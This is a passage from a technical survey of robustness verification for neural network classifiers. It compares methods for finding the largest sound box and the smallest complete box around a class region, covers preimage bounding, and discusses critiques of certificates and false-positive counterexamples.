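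A program that needs only r can make fewer calls by taking the faces in random order and remembering the greatest distance so far. For each new face, it uses one call to check whether R extends further than that, and runs a binary search only if it does. On average, at most about 8 of the 1,568 faces need a binary search, so the total is about 1,630 calls.

With an approximate verifier, the search finds only a lower limit on the largest sound r, which *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) calls a "certified lower bound". Binary search works well with interval bound propagation, the certification method in *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023), because the ranges it computes can only widen as r grows. On the three-ReLU network that produces the L-shaped region, interval bound propagation guarantees a score of at least 1 − r for any r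 up to 1. The search therefore finds the true optimum, r = 1, although growing one face at a time with the same method gave a box of area 3. The method does badly on the complete interval because it could not move the top face in from 10. The smallest r it can prove is therefore 9, which gives all of D.

### The apothem

In geometry, the apothem of a regular polygon is the distance from its centre to the middle of a side. The natural counterpart for a box around x is the distance from x to the nearest face, ignoring faces on the edge of D because they cannot move further out. If this is what the measure that Papamichail and colleagues introduce in their companion paper means, it is easy to optimize.

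A box with an apothem of at least a contains the symmetric interval with r = a, so if the box is sound, that interval is too. The greatest apothem of any sound interval is therefore the largest r for which the symmetric interval is sound, and a search through the symmetric intervals finds it. Moving all the faces outwards together, one level at a time, takes at most k − 1 calls, which matches the companion paper's claim that the number of calls is linear in the domain's diameter. Binary search reduces this to about log₂ k calls.

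Checking one box is enough to decide whether any sound interval has an apothem of at least a, because every candidate contains that box. No single box settles the same question for volume. In the L-shaped example, the sound intervals [0,6] × [0,2] and [0,2] × [0,4] both have an area of at least 8, but their intersection has an area of only 4. Even if the verifier accepts the intersection, that does not show whether a sound interval with an area of at least 8 exists.

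The apothem is easy to maximize because it is measured from x. The length of a box's shortest side seems similar but is hard to maximize. Suppose every coordinate can be −1, 0 or 1, and x is all zeros. Suppose also that R contains every input with at least one zero, and possibly one unknown input h with no zeros. A box with no side of length 0 includes −1 or 1 in every coordinate, so it contains at least one of the 2ⁿ inputs without zeros. It is sound only if h is the only such input in it. A search that can query the network only about boxes may therefore need 2ⁿ calls to determine whether the shortest side can be 1, which is more than a million for n = 20. Finding the greatest apothem for the same region takes one call, because the only symmetric interval larger than {x} is D.

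The apothem of the least complete interval is an upper bound on the apothem of any sound interval, because adding points to a box cannot reduce its apothem. In the L-shaped example, this bound is 3, the distance from x to the top face of the least complete interval, but the largest apothem of any sound interval is 1.

Several sound intervals can share the greatest apothem. The three sound intervals [0,2] × [0,2], [0,6] × [0,2] and [0,2] × [0,4] all have an apothem of 1, but the first is not maximal. A program can find a maximal interval with the greatest possible apothem by first finding the largest symmetric interval and then growing it with one pass over the faces.

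Starting from the largest symmetric interval can also increase the volume of the result. Adding the rectangle [0,5] × [0,3] to the L-shaped region makes it the largest sound interval, but no single pass from {x} finds it. The largest symmetric interval is then [0,3] × [0,3], and a pass from there ends at [0,5] × [0,3] whatever the order of the faces. But a symmetric start can also rule out the largest sound interval. If R is the union of [0,3] × [0,3] and [0,10] × [0,1], the search stops at the square, with area 9, and misses the strip, with area 10.

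### Other fixed shapes

A search along a chain also works for boxes that are not symmetric, as long as their proportions are fixed in advance. Choose a positive number dᵢ for each coordinate, and let the box extend a distance r·dᵢ from x in coordinate i. The boxes are again nested, so binary search over r finds the largest sound one. In the L-shaped example, the proportions (5, 1) give [0,6] × [0,2], which is the largest sound interval of any proportions, and (1, 3) give [0,2] × [0,4]. Maximizing volume is hard because the proportions must be chosen too.

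Some methods derive the shape from data before certification. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) adds a matrix to a linear programming method so that some directions allow larger changes than others. If the matrix mixes coordinates, the certified region is tilted and is not a box. In the paper's spam detection experiments, the certification margins were larger than with uniform changes.

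*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) applies unequal proportions to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and predicts the most common label. The noise has a different strength σᵢ in each coordinate, and the certified region contains the changes δ for which

(Σᵢ |δᵢ/σᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ R′.

Here R′ depends on how often the two most common labels occur. The strengths σᵢ determine the shape and R′ the scale. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and may not hold for the original network.

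The paper measures these regions by certified radius, which resembles the apothem, and by ALM, which resembles the volume. The certified radius is the smallest semi-axis, the shortest distance from the centre to the boundary along a coordinate. ALM is the geometric mean of all the semi-axes, so it is never smaller than the radius. The paper presents ALM as an auxiliary measure of size, not a formal guarantee. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to the same amount, the region only guarantees safety up to the smallest semi-axis, and ALM can be large even when that semi-axis is small.

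### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two labels, checking soundness is simple arithmetic. Let the predicted label's lead over the other be w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + b, and let m be its value at x. Changing coordinate i in one direction reduces the lead, and changing it in the other increases it. If a box extends a distance tᵢ from x in the harmful direction, the lead can fall by at most |wᵢ|tᵢ because of that coordinate. All the reductions can occur together at one corner, so the box is sound exactly when

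|w₁|t₁ + … + |wₙ|tₙ ≤ m.

Suppose first that the box extends equally far on both sides in each coordinate. Its volume is then 2ⁿ times the product of the tᵢ. The n terms |wᵢ|tᵢ have a sum of at most m, and their product is greatest when they are all equal. If no edge of D gets in the way and no weight is zero, the best choice is therefore

tᵢ = m/(n|wᵢ|).

Each coordinate uses the same share of the margin, so the less sensitive ones get longer sides. For w = (4, 1) and m = 4, the formula gives t = (0.5, 2), with product 1. The largest symmetric interval has r = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so its product is 0.8² = 0.64.

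Other measures lead to different boxes for the same classifier:

| Quantity maximized | t₁ | t₂ | Smallest | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest distance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| product | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| sum | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Maximizing the sum of the distances uses the entire margin on the least sensitive coordinate, so the box becomes a line segment. If the smallest distance is maximized instead, every coordinate gets the same distance, whatever its weight.

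The volume formula gives an interval whose advantage in volume over the symmetric interval grows quickly with n. The ratio of the two volumes is the arithmetic mean of the |wᵢ| divided by their geometric mean, raised to the power n. For weights 4 and 1, this is 1.25² = 1.5625. For 784 coordinates, half with weight 4 and half with weight 1, it is 1.25⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁷⁶.

A box can also extend to the edge of D in every harmless direction at no cost. If that edge is at distance cᵢ from x, side i has length cᵢ + tᵢ, and the best length is

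cᵢ + tᵢ = (m + |w₁|c₁ + … + |wₙ|cₙ)/(n|wᵢ|),

provided that this is at least cᵢ and the side fits inside D. In the example with c = (1, 1), the sides have lengths 1.125 and 4.5, and the area is 5.0625. The earlier choice t = (0.5, 2) would give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

With more than two labels, each competing label adds another linear inequality, and so do the edges of D. The logarithm of the volume is a concave function of the side lengths, so an ordinary convex optimizer can approximate the largest box to any required accuracy.

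A ReLU network is linear within any region where no ReLU switches between active and inactive, so the same formulas apply there. A useful box usually crosses many of these regions, and the weights wᵢ differ between them.

### Maximizing volume with relaxed bounds

For real networks, researchers have used heuristics to look for large sound boxes. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, maximize the box's volume. Each box extends a distance εᵢ on both sides of x in coordinate i. They maximize the sum of the logarithms of the εᵢ, which is equivalent to maximizing their product but numerically more stable. They require the predicted label's score to exceed every other label's score by at least a small constant δ.

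A gradient method needs a condition for soundness that varies smoothly enough with the εᵢ, so Liu and colleagues replace the exact scores with computed bounds. In the first layer, the lower bound on each weighted sum is its value at x minus the sum of the terms |wᵢ|εᵢ, as for a linear classifier. If the input u of a ReLU can range from l < 0 to h > 0, they enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines:

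ku ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ ku − kl, with k = h/(h − l).

For l = −2 and h = 6, the lines are ¾u and ¾u + 1.5. The upper line is the same as in the triangle relaxation, but the lower one is looser. At u = −2 it allows an output of −1.5, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

The program passes these lines through the network to obtain bounds on the scores. It also runs interval bound propagation, which treats each ReLU exactly but ignores dependencies between values. Neither method is always better, so the program keeps the tighter bound at every layer. It then compares the predicted label's lowest possible score with each other label's highest possible score, even though these extremes may occur at different inputs.

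The optimizer uses the gradients of these bounds to identify which sides it can lengthen with the least effect on the bounds. It applies the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns the constraints into penalties and adjusts the penalty weights until the solution satisfies the constraints.

In exact arithmetic, any εᵢ that satisfy the constraints give a sound interval. But the interval may not be the largest, or even maximal, because the bounds are loose and the optimizer may stop at a local optimum. Requiring equal distances on both sides of x shrinks the interval further. In the L-shaped example with x = (5, 1), the right face cannot go beyond 6, so the left face must stay at 4. The largest box of this kind is [4,6] × [0,2], with area 4 instead of 12. A 2021 method by Li and colleagues removes this restriction but still relies on relaxed bounds.

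### Optimization guided by an exact verifier

*Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) combines gradients with a more precise verifier. Its system, MaRVeL, can in principle maximize various norms of the side lengths, but the implementation maximizes their sum. On binary inputs, this sum is the number of free coordinates, so boxes have the same order by sum as by volume, and the hardness result for volume also applies to the sum.

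MaRVeL starts from {x} and submits one box at a time to a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming. A faster approximate verifier first rules out the rival labels that clearly cannot overtake the predicted label. For each remaining rival, the mixed-integer solver finds the weakest points, which are the inputs in the box where the predicted label's lead over that rival is smallest.

These points provide a gradient, which the verifier's yes-or-no answer does not. A forward and backward pass through the network at a weakest point shows which changes would reduce the lead further. MaRVeL combines this with the gradient of the box's size to move the faces, mostly away from the weakest points. It can adjust all 2n faces in one round, whereas the simple growing search calls the verifier several times for each face.

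If a box fails, MaRVeL returns to the last sound one and freezes some of its faces. In an example with two inputs, x is (0.075, 0.93) and each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The top face reaches the edge of the domain at 1. At step 89 the verifier finds a counterexample at (0.88, 0.649), beyond both the right and bottom faces of the last sound box, so MaRVeL freezes them at 0.878 and 0.649. One step later, the verifier finds a counterexample at (0.055, 0.649), and MaRVeL freezes the left face at 0.065. No face can move any further, so the search returns [0.065, 0.878] × [0.649, 1].

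MaRVeL returns only boxes that the verifier has proved sound. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also prove that the returned box is maximal, provided that the verifier is precise, the steps are small, the search ends because every face is frozen, and each failure freezes as few faces as possible. Their implementation departs from these conditions to save time. It encodes at most 200 neurons per layer exactly, stops each solver run after 100 seconds, and freezes every face that a counterexample lies beyond.

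The L-shaped region shows how the last shortcut can lead to a much smaller box. Suppose a search has reached [0,2] × [0,2] and tries to move the right and top faces out slightly. The weakest point is the new upper right corner, which lies beyond both old faces. Freezing both faces leaves the area at 4, while freezing only the top face lets the right one move out to 6, which raises the area to 12. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen nevertheless got smaller boxes within an hour when they froze fewer faces, because counterexamples tend to cluster and the search spent many rounds on failed boxes.

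The simple growing search can start from any sound interval, so a program can take the box from either heuristic and make one pass over its faces with an exact verifier. The resulting sound interval is at least as large as the original box and is guaranteed to be maximal, which neither heuristic guarantees on its own.

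## What the intervals have shown in practice

Papamichail and colleagues evaluate their algorithms with their own system, ParallelepipedoNN, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion MNIST. Each image has 784 greyscale pixels. In their companion paper, they report at least a two-fold improvement in minimum edge length, the length of a box's shortest side, but call this result preliminary.

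### Longer edges and larger volumes

The value of a doubled edge depends on which boxes are compared. For a linear classifier, replacing the sound box of greatest volume with the largest symmetric interval multiplies the smallest distance from x to a face by the ratio of the largest weight to the average weight. The distance therefore doubles when the largest weight is twice the average. In the earlier example with weights of 4 and 1, it grows by a factor of only 1.6, while the volume shrinks by a factor of about 10⁷⁶.

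A box can also be no safer than the largest symmetric interval even though its shortest edge is longer. Let D be [0,10], R be [0,6] and x be 5. The largest symmetric interval is [4,6], of length 2, and the largest sound interval is [0,6], of length 6. An attacker who raises the input by 1.1 moves it outside both intervals and changes the prediction.

Liu and colleagues, who maximize volume with relaxed bounds, found that their non-uniform boxes had larger volumes than uniform ones. The boxes were larger still for networks trained to resist attacks, and their shapes varied less from input to input. Liu and colleagues use this similarity in shape to measure how robust each input feature is.

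In 784 dimensions, lengthening every side of a box by 1 percent multiplies its volume by about 2,400, so a huge gain in volume can come from a change too small to matter to an attacker. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's MaRVeL maximizes the sum of the side lengths instead. The three groups optimize different quantities, and a box that scores best on one can score poorly on another.

### What a complete interval is good for

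Complete intervals are useful for statements about whole sets of inputs. They add little for a single input, because running the network gives the label directly.

In the earlier grading example, a student can get a B with any mark from 0 to 10 in the quiz, the exam or the homework, but not with a project mark of 9 or more, which earns an A on its own. On the grid with steps of 0.2, the smallest complete interval therefore limits only the project mark, to [0, 8.8].

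Control systems offer a more practical use. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) computes a region containing every state from which a network would steer a vehicle into an obstacle, so any state outside the region is safe for the next step. Repeating the calculation backwards bounds the states that lead to a collision several steps later. The method needs an outer bound because an inner one could leave out a dangerous state.

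Kotha and colleagues also consider a classifier with two ordinary labels and a third score for "unfamiliar input". They bound the region where at least one ordinary label scores as high as the third. If the bound stays close to the training data, the classifier treats everything further away as unfamiliar. Testing on samples could not establish this, since there would always be untested distant inputs.

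### Why complete intervals are nearly empty for images

A sound interval and a complete one together bracket R, but the bracket becomes much wider as the number of coordinates grows. Let D be [0,1]ⁿ and let R contain the inputs with y₁ + … + yₙ ≥ θ. To find the lowest value of one coordinate in R, set all the others to 1. The lower face of the least complete interval is then at

max(0, θ − (n − 1)).

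For n = 2 and θ = 1.5, the lower face is at 0.5, so the least complete interval is [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1], which excludes three quarters of D. For n = 784, the face is at 0 unless θ exceeds 783. With θ = 700, an image belongs to R only if its average brightness is above 0.89, yet the least complete interval is all of D, because any one pixel can be completely black if the other 783 are bright enough.

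The same calculation works for any linear classifier with two labels. Let M be the largest lead the predicted label has anywhere in D. Moving coordinate i away from its best value reduces the lead by |wᵢ| per unit, so the smallest complete interval has length M/|wᵢ| in that coordinate, or the full range if that is shorter. The interval is therefore shorter than the full range only if moving the coordinate across that range changes the lead by more than M.

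The largest sound interval has length M/(n|wᵢ|), provided that this box fits in D and contains x. It is exactly 1/n as long in every coordinate as a least complete interval that D does not cut off. In the two-dimensional example with x = (0.8, 0.8), the sound box is [0.75, 1] × [0.75, 1], a quarter of the complete box's area. With 784 coordinates, the complete box has 784⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²²⁶⁹, times the volume of the sound box. If a linear image classifier's complete interval excludes some values of every pixel, its sound interval has sides shorter than 1/784, which is less than a third of one grey level and too small to see.

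A simple test gives a similar answer for trained networks, though they are not linear. The upper face for a pixel can't move in from 255 if any input with the right label has that pixel at 255. One way to find such an input is to set the pixel to 255 in an image the network assigns to the class, then run the network again. The face can move inwards only if this change alters the prediction for every image in the class, including the ones with the largest lead. Testing both extremes of all 784 pixels takes 1,568 runs per image and no verifier. Changing one pixel of a digit seldom changes its predicted label, and moving a face would require the change to do so for thousands of digits, so the least complete interval of an ordinary MNIST classifier is probably the whole domain.

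Class regions also extend far beyond recognizable images. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that formal verification methods certify inputs far enough from the training data as robust. Such inputs have a label and a sound interval even if they look like noise, and the complete interval has to include all of them.

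Complete intervals are therefore more promising when there are few inputs, or when one coordinate can determine the prediction by itself, as the project mark can. They may also suit classifiers that assign most of the domain to an "unfamiliar" label.

### Earlier methods that bound a class from outside

Papamichail and colleagues claim that the literature had not examined complete certifications. Research on preimages is the best test of this claim. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it, so the class region R is the preimage of the outputs that give label c the highest score. A complete interval is a box that contains R.

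Kotha and colleagues set out in 2023 to find a set that provably contains all inputs that lead to given outputs. For a chosen direction c, they solve

minimize c·y over the inputs y in D whose outputs satisfy the given linear conditions.

The result is a half-space that contains the whole preimage, and intersecting several such half-spaces gives a tighter region. If c is 1 or −1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the minimum gives a face of the least complete interval. Kotha and colleagues first formulate the problem exactly, as a mixed-integer linear program, and then relax it. Solving the exact program for all 2n faces would produce the whole interval.

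Taken literally, the priority claim is too strong. Kotha and colleagues do not look for a smallest box around an input x or count oracle calls, so those parts of the work by Papamichail and colleagues may well be new. But even the pairing of inner and outer bounds has a precedent. *PREMAP* (2024) computes both for the same preimage, with the goal of making the inner one as large as possible and the outer one as small as possible. In its example, a network with two inputs and four scores assigns positions to parking lots, and the target is a class region with ties included, where the first score is at least as high as the other three.

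Kotha and colleagues also address a difficulty with complete checks that arises because the ranges computed inside the network are almost useless when the input is restricted only to D. Their algorithm, INVPROP, uses the condition on the output as well, and repeatedly tightens the bounds on all layers. It avoids linear programming solvers by optimizing a dual problem on a graphics processor. Every feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound.

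The three-ReLU network for the L-shaped region shows how much an output condition can help. Interval bound propagation could shrink the complete interval only to [0,7] × [0,10]. Suppose a program instead replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation, using linear programming to bound the ReLU inputs. It then requires the score to be at least 0 and maximizes y₁ and y₂ in turn:

| Round | Complete interval | Area |
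|---|---|---|
| start | [0, 10] × [0, 10] | 100 |
| 1 | [0, 6.98] × [0, 5.42] | 37.8 |
| 2 | [0, 6.30] × [0, 4.52] | 28.5 |
| limit | [0, 6.17] × [0, 4.31] | 26.6 |

Each round narrows the input ranges, which makes the triangles smaller in the next. The limit is close to the least complete interval, [0,6] × [0,4], although the program never splits a ReLU into cases. INVPROP also applies the output condition to the bounds inside the network. In one of the control experiments by Kotha and colleagues, repeated tightening reduced the volume of the outer region by four orders of magnitude.

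For a control problem called the double integrator, their outer regions were more than 2,500 times tighter than earlier ones, and the computation was 2.5 times faster. For a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state, the regions were 257 times tighter and the computation 3.29 times faster. Both problems have few dimensions, so these results do not show that tight outer bounds are possible for images.

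The method also speeds up the sound check. When checking whether a lead can become negative, a verifier may restrict its search to inputs where the lead is at most 0. This narrows the ranges without removing any counterexamples. Kotha and colleagues used this restriction to verify more robustness properties than earlier tools did on several benchmarks, including a network with 167,000 neurons.

*BernBRS* (2026) intersects each neuron's computed range with the range the neuron is required to satisfy. If a lower bound then exceeds the corresponding upper bound, no input meets the requirements. In a complete check, such a contradiction would prove that a slab contains no member of R.

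### Boxes, polytopes and unions of boxes

Boxes are easy to describe, but other shapes fit R better. A polytope is a region bounded by flat faces, which may be tilted. These are the best possible areas for the L-shaped region, whose own area is 16:

| Shape | Largest inside R | Smallest around R |
|---|---|---|
| one box | 12 | 24 |
| one convex polytope | 12 | 20 |
| two boxes | 16 | 16 |

The outer polytope adds one inequality to the box, y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 10, which cuts off part of the notch. No convex polytope can remove the notch completely, but two boxes together match R exactly.

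Tilted faces matter more for the control problem of Kotha and colleagues. The state consists of a position p and a velocity v. If the controller applies an acceleration u, the next position is p + v + u/2 and the next velocity is v + u. The obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. Eliminating u shows that every state that leads into it satisfies

4.375 ≤ p + v/2 ≤ 5.125,

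whatever the controller does. If velocities range from −1 to 1, this slanted strip has area 1.5. The smallest box around the strip needs positions from 3.875 to 5.625, so its area is 3.5.

In high dimensions, a single tilted face can describe a region exactly when all 1,568 faces of a box exclude nothing. This can happen when R is the region y₁ + … + yₙ ≥ θ, for which the direction c = (1, …, 1) gives the exact bound θ. But nobody knows the right directions for a network in advance, and there are infinitely many to choose from. A box's 2n directions are fixed, and its ranges can be read one coordinate at a time, which is harder with an inequality that involves 784 pixels.

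Unions of boxes can approximate any region on a continuous domain, but they may need very many boxes. For example, suppose R is the set of inputs with 20 binary coordinates and at most 9 ones. One linear inequality describes R, but covering R exactly with boxes takes at least 167,960 of them, one for each input with exactly 9 ones. Two of these inputs can't share a box, because that box would also contain an input with more than 9 ones.

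Computing an exact description of the preimage is intractable in general. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The least complete interval avoids this computation because it needs only the extreme values of each coordinate.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) aims to cover only part of the preimage. The user chooses a share, such as 95 percent, and the method looks for disjoint polytopes, which may be boxes, that lie inside the preimage and together cover at least that share of its estimated volume. The guarantee holds only with a probability the user chooses, so a verifier would still have to check a box before the box could count as a sound interval.

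Preimage methods have begun to address attacks on images too. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) considers patch attacks, in which graffiti or a sunbeam covers part of a traffic sign. If the patch is fixed in place but its contents are arbitrary, the possible images form a box in which each pixel under the patch spans its full range and every other pixel has a single value. If that box is sound, no patch in that place can change the label.

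### Certified inputs that are wrong

People can easily mistake a sound interval for protection against attacks because it is called a guarantee. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their main objection is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. If an attacker has already altered the input, the certificate applies to the wrong label. In the extreme case, a useless classifier that gives every input the same label gets the largest possible certificate everywhere.

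Attackers can produce such cases deliberately. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses standard verification methods to prove that whole regions around adversarial examples keep the attacker's label. Every input in a sound interval of this kind is a successful attack. A complete interval doesn't help detect these attacks either, since every input wrongly labelled c lies in the class region for c.

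What a certificate covers also depends on how distance is measured. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much of a certificate remains if the attacker uses a different measure. A certificate for Euclidean distance r covers changes to all n coordinates at once only if each changes by at most r/√n, which is r/28 for an image with 784 pixels. Rotations and shifts fit these measures poorly. A person would hardly notice a digit moving sideways by one pixel, but the move can turn black pixels white, which takes the image outside any box with narrow ranges for those pixels.

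Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them, because they show where not to search. A maximal sound interval is especially revealing because there is a counterexample just beyond every face that stops short of the edge of D, so the attacker also learns where the prediction changes. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues discuss two replies. One is that partial protection is still an improvement. They accept this but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. The other is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who know the limits. They answer that people without this knowledge will rely on certificates as the methods spread, so researchers should explain the limits now.

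The first reply is stronger when the correct labels are known. On a labelled test set, a researcher can discard the misclassified images, and each remaining sound interval shows that no change within it alters a correct prediction. This measures the network's resistance to a defined kind of change. The objection still fully applies to new inputs after deployment, whose correct labels nobody has checked. Certificates do give some information about these inputs. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* reports that they can help improve accuracy on data similar to the training data, but that standard methods are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

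Cullen and colleagues also ask for open, carefully audited code, since a flaw in the program can invalidate the certificate. Tsao and Talbot propose a solver called JET, which runs its search on a graphics processor and accounts for rounding errors as it goes.

### Counterexamples that are not faults

A failed sound check can also be misread. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use "false positive" for a counterexample in which the network's new label is reasonable. In one, α,β-CROWN alters an image of a 0 until the network classifies it as a 6, and the altered image looks like a 6. In the search for a sound interval, a false positive would stop one of the interval's faces at a boundary where the label should change.

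To count these cases, Afzal and colleagues replaced the human expert with a group of other networks, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. They treated a label as reasonable if about 30 percent of the group chose it. They report false positive rates of 6.9 percent for MNIST and 1.95 percent for CIFAR-10, which match the first result listed for each data set (48 of 695 counterexamples and 12 of 615). Over all the networks and settings they list, the rates are 5.7 percent for MNIST and 3.4 percent for CIFAR-10.

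Checking the 695 MNIST counterexamples by hand raised the number of false positives from 48 to 79, or 11.4 percent. Of the 48 supposed false positives, 13 were real faults, but 44 of the other 647 counterexamples were reasonable. (The paper gives 12.86 percent, but its figure of 88.63 percent for real faults agrees with 11.4.) The same check gave 5.7 percent for CIFAR-10. Most counterexamples were therefore real faults by this standard, even on MNIST, where digits often resemble one another.

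Afzal and colleagues address this by letting the prediction vary among all the labels the group considers reasonable for the original image. The verifier then searches only for inputs where the network predicts a label outside that set. On the same MNIST network and setting, false positives fell to 22 of 682, or 3.2 percent. Across all the MNIST tests, the number of images the verifier could prove robust rose from 1,572 to 1,682.

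The same change works for intervals. R becomes the set of inputs with any of the permitted labels, and the search for a sound interval proceeds as before. Because the new R contains the old one, every sound interval remains sound, and some can grow. The smallest complete interval either stays the same or grows, and if it grows it becomes even less informative.

Afzal and colleagues also require the network's label for the original image to be one that the group of networks accepts as reasonable. This partly answers the objection that certificates cover wrong predictions, because an input that only one network misclassifies no longer qualifies. An attacked input would still qualify if enough of the group misclassified it.
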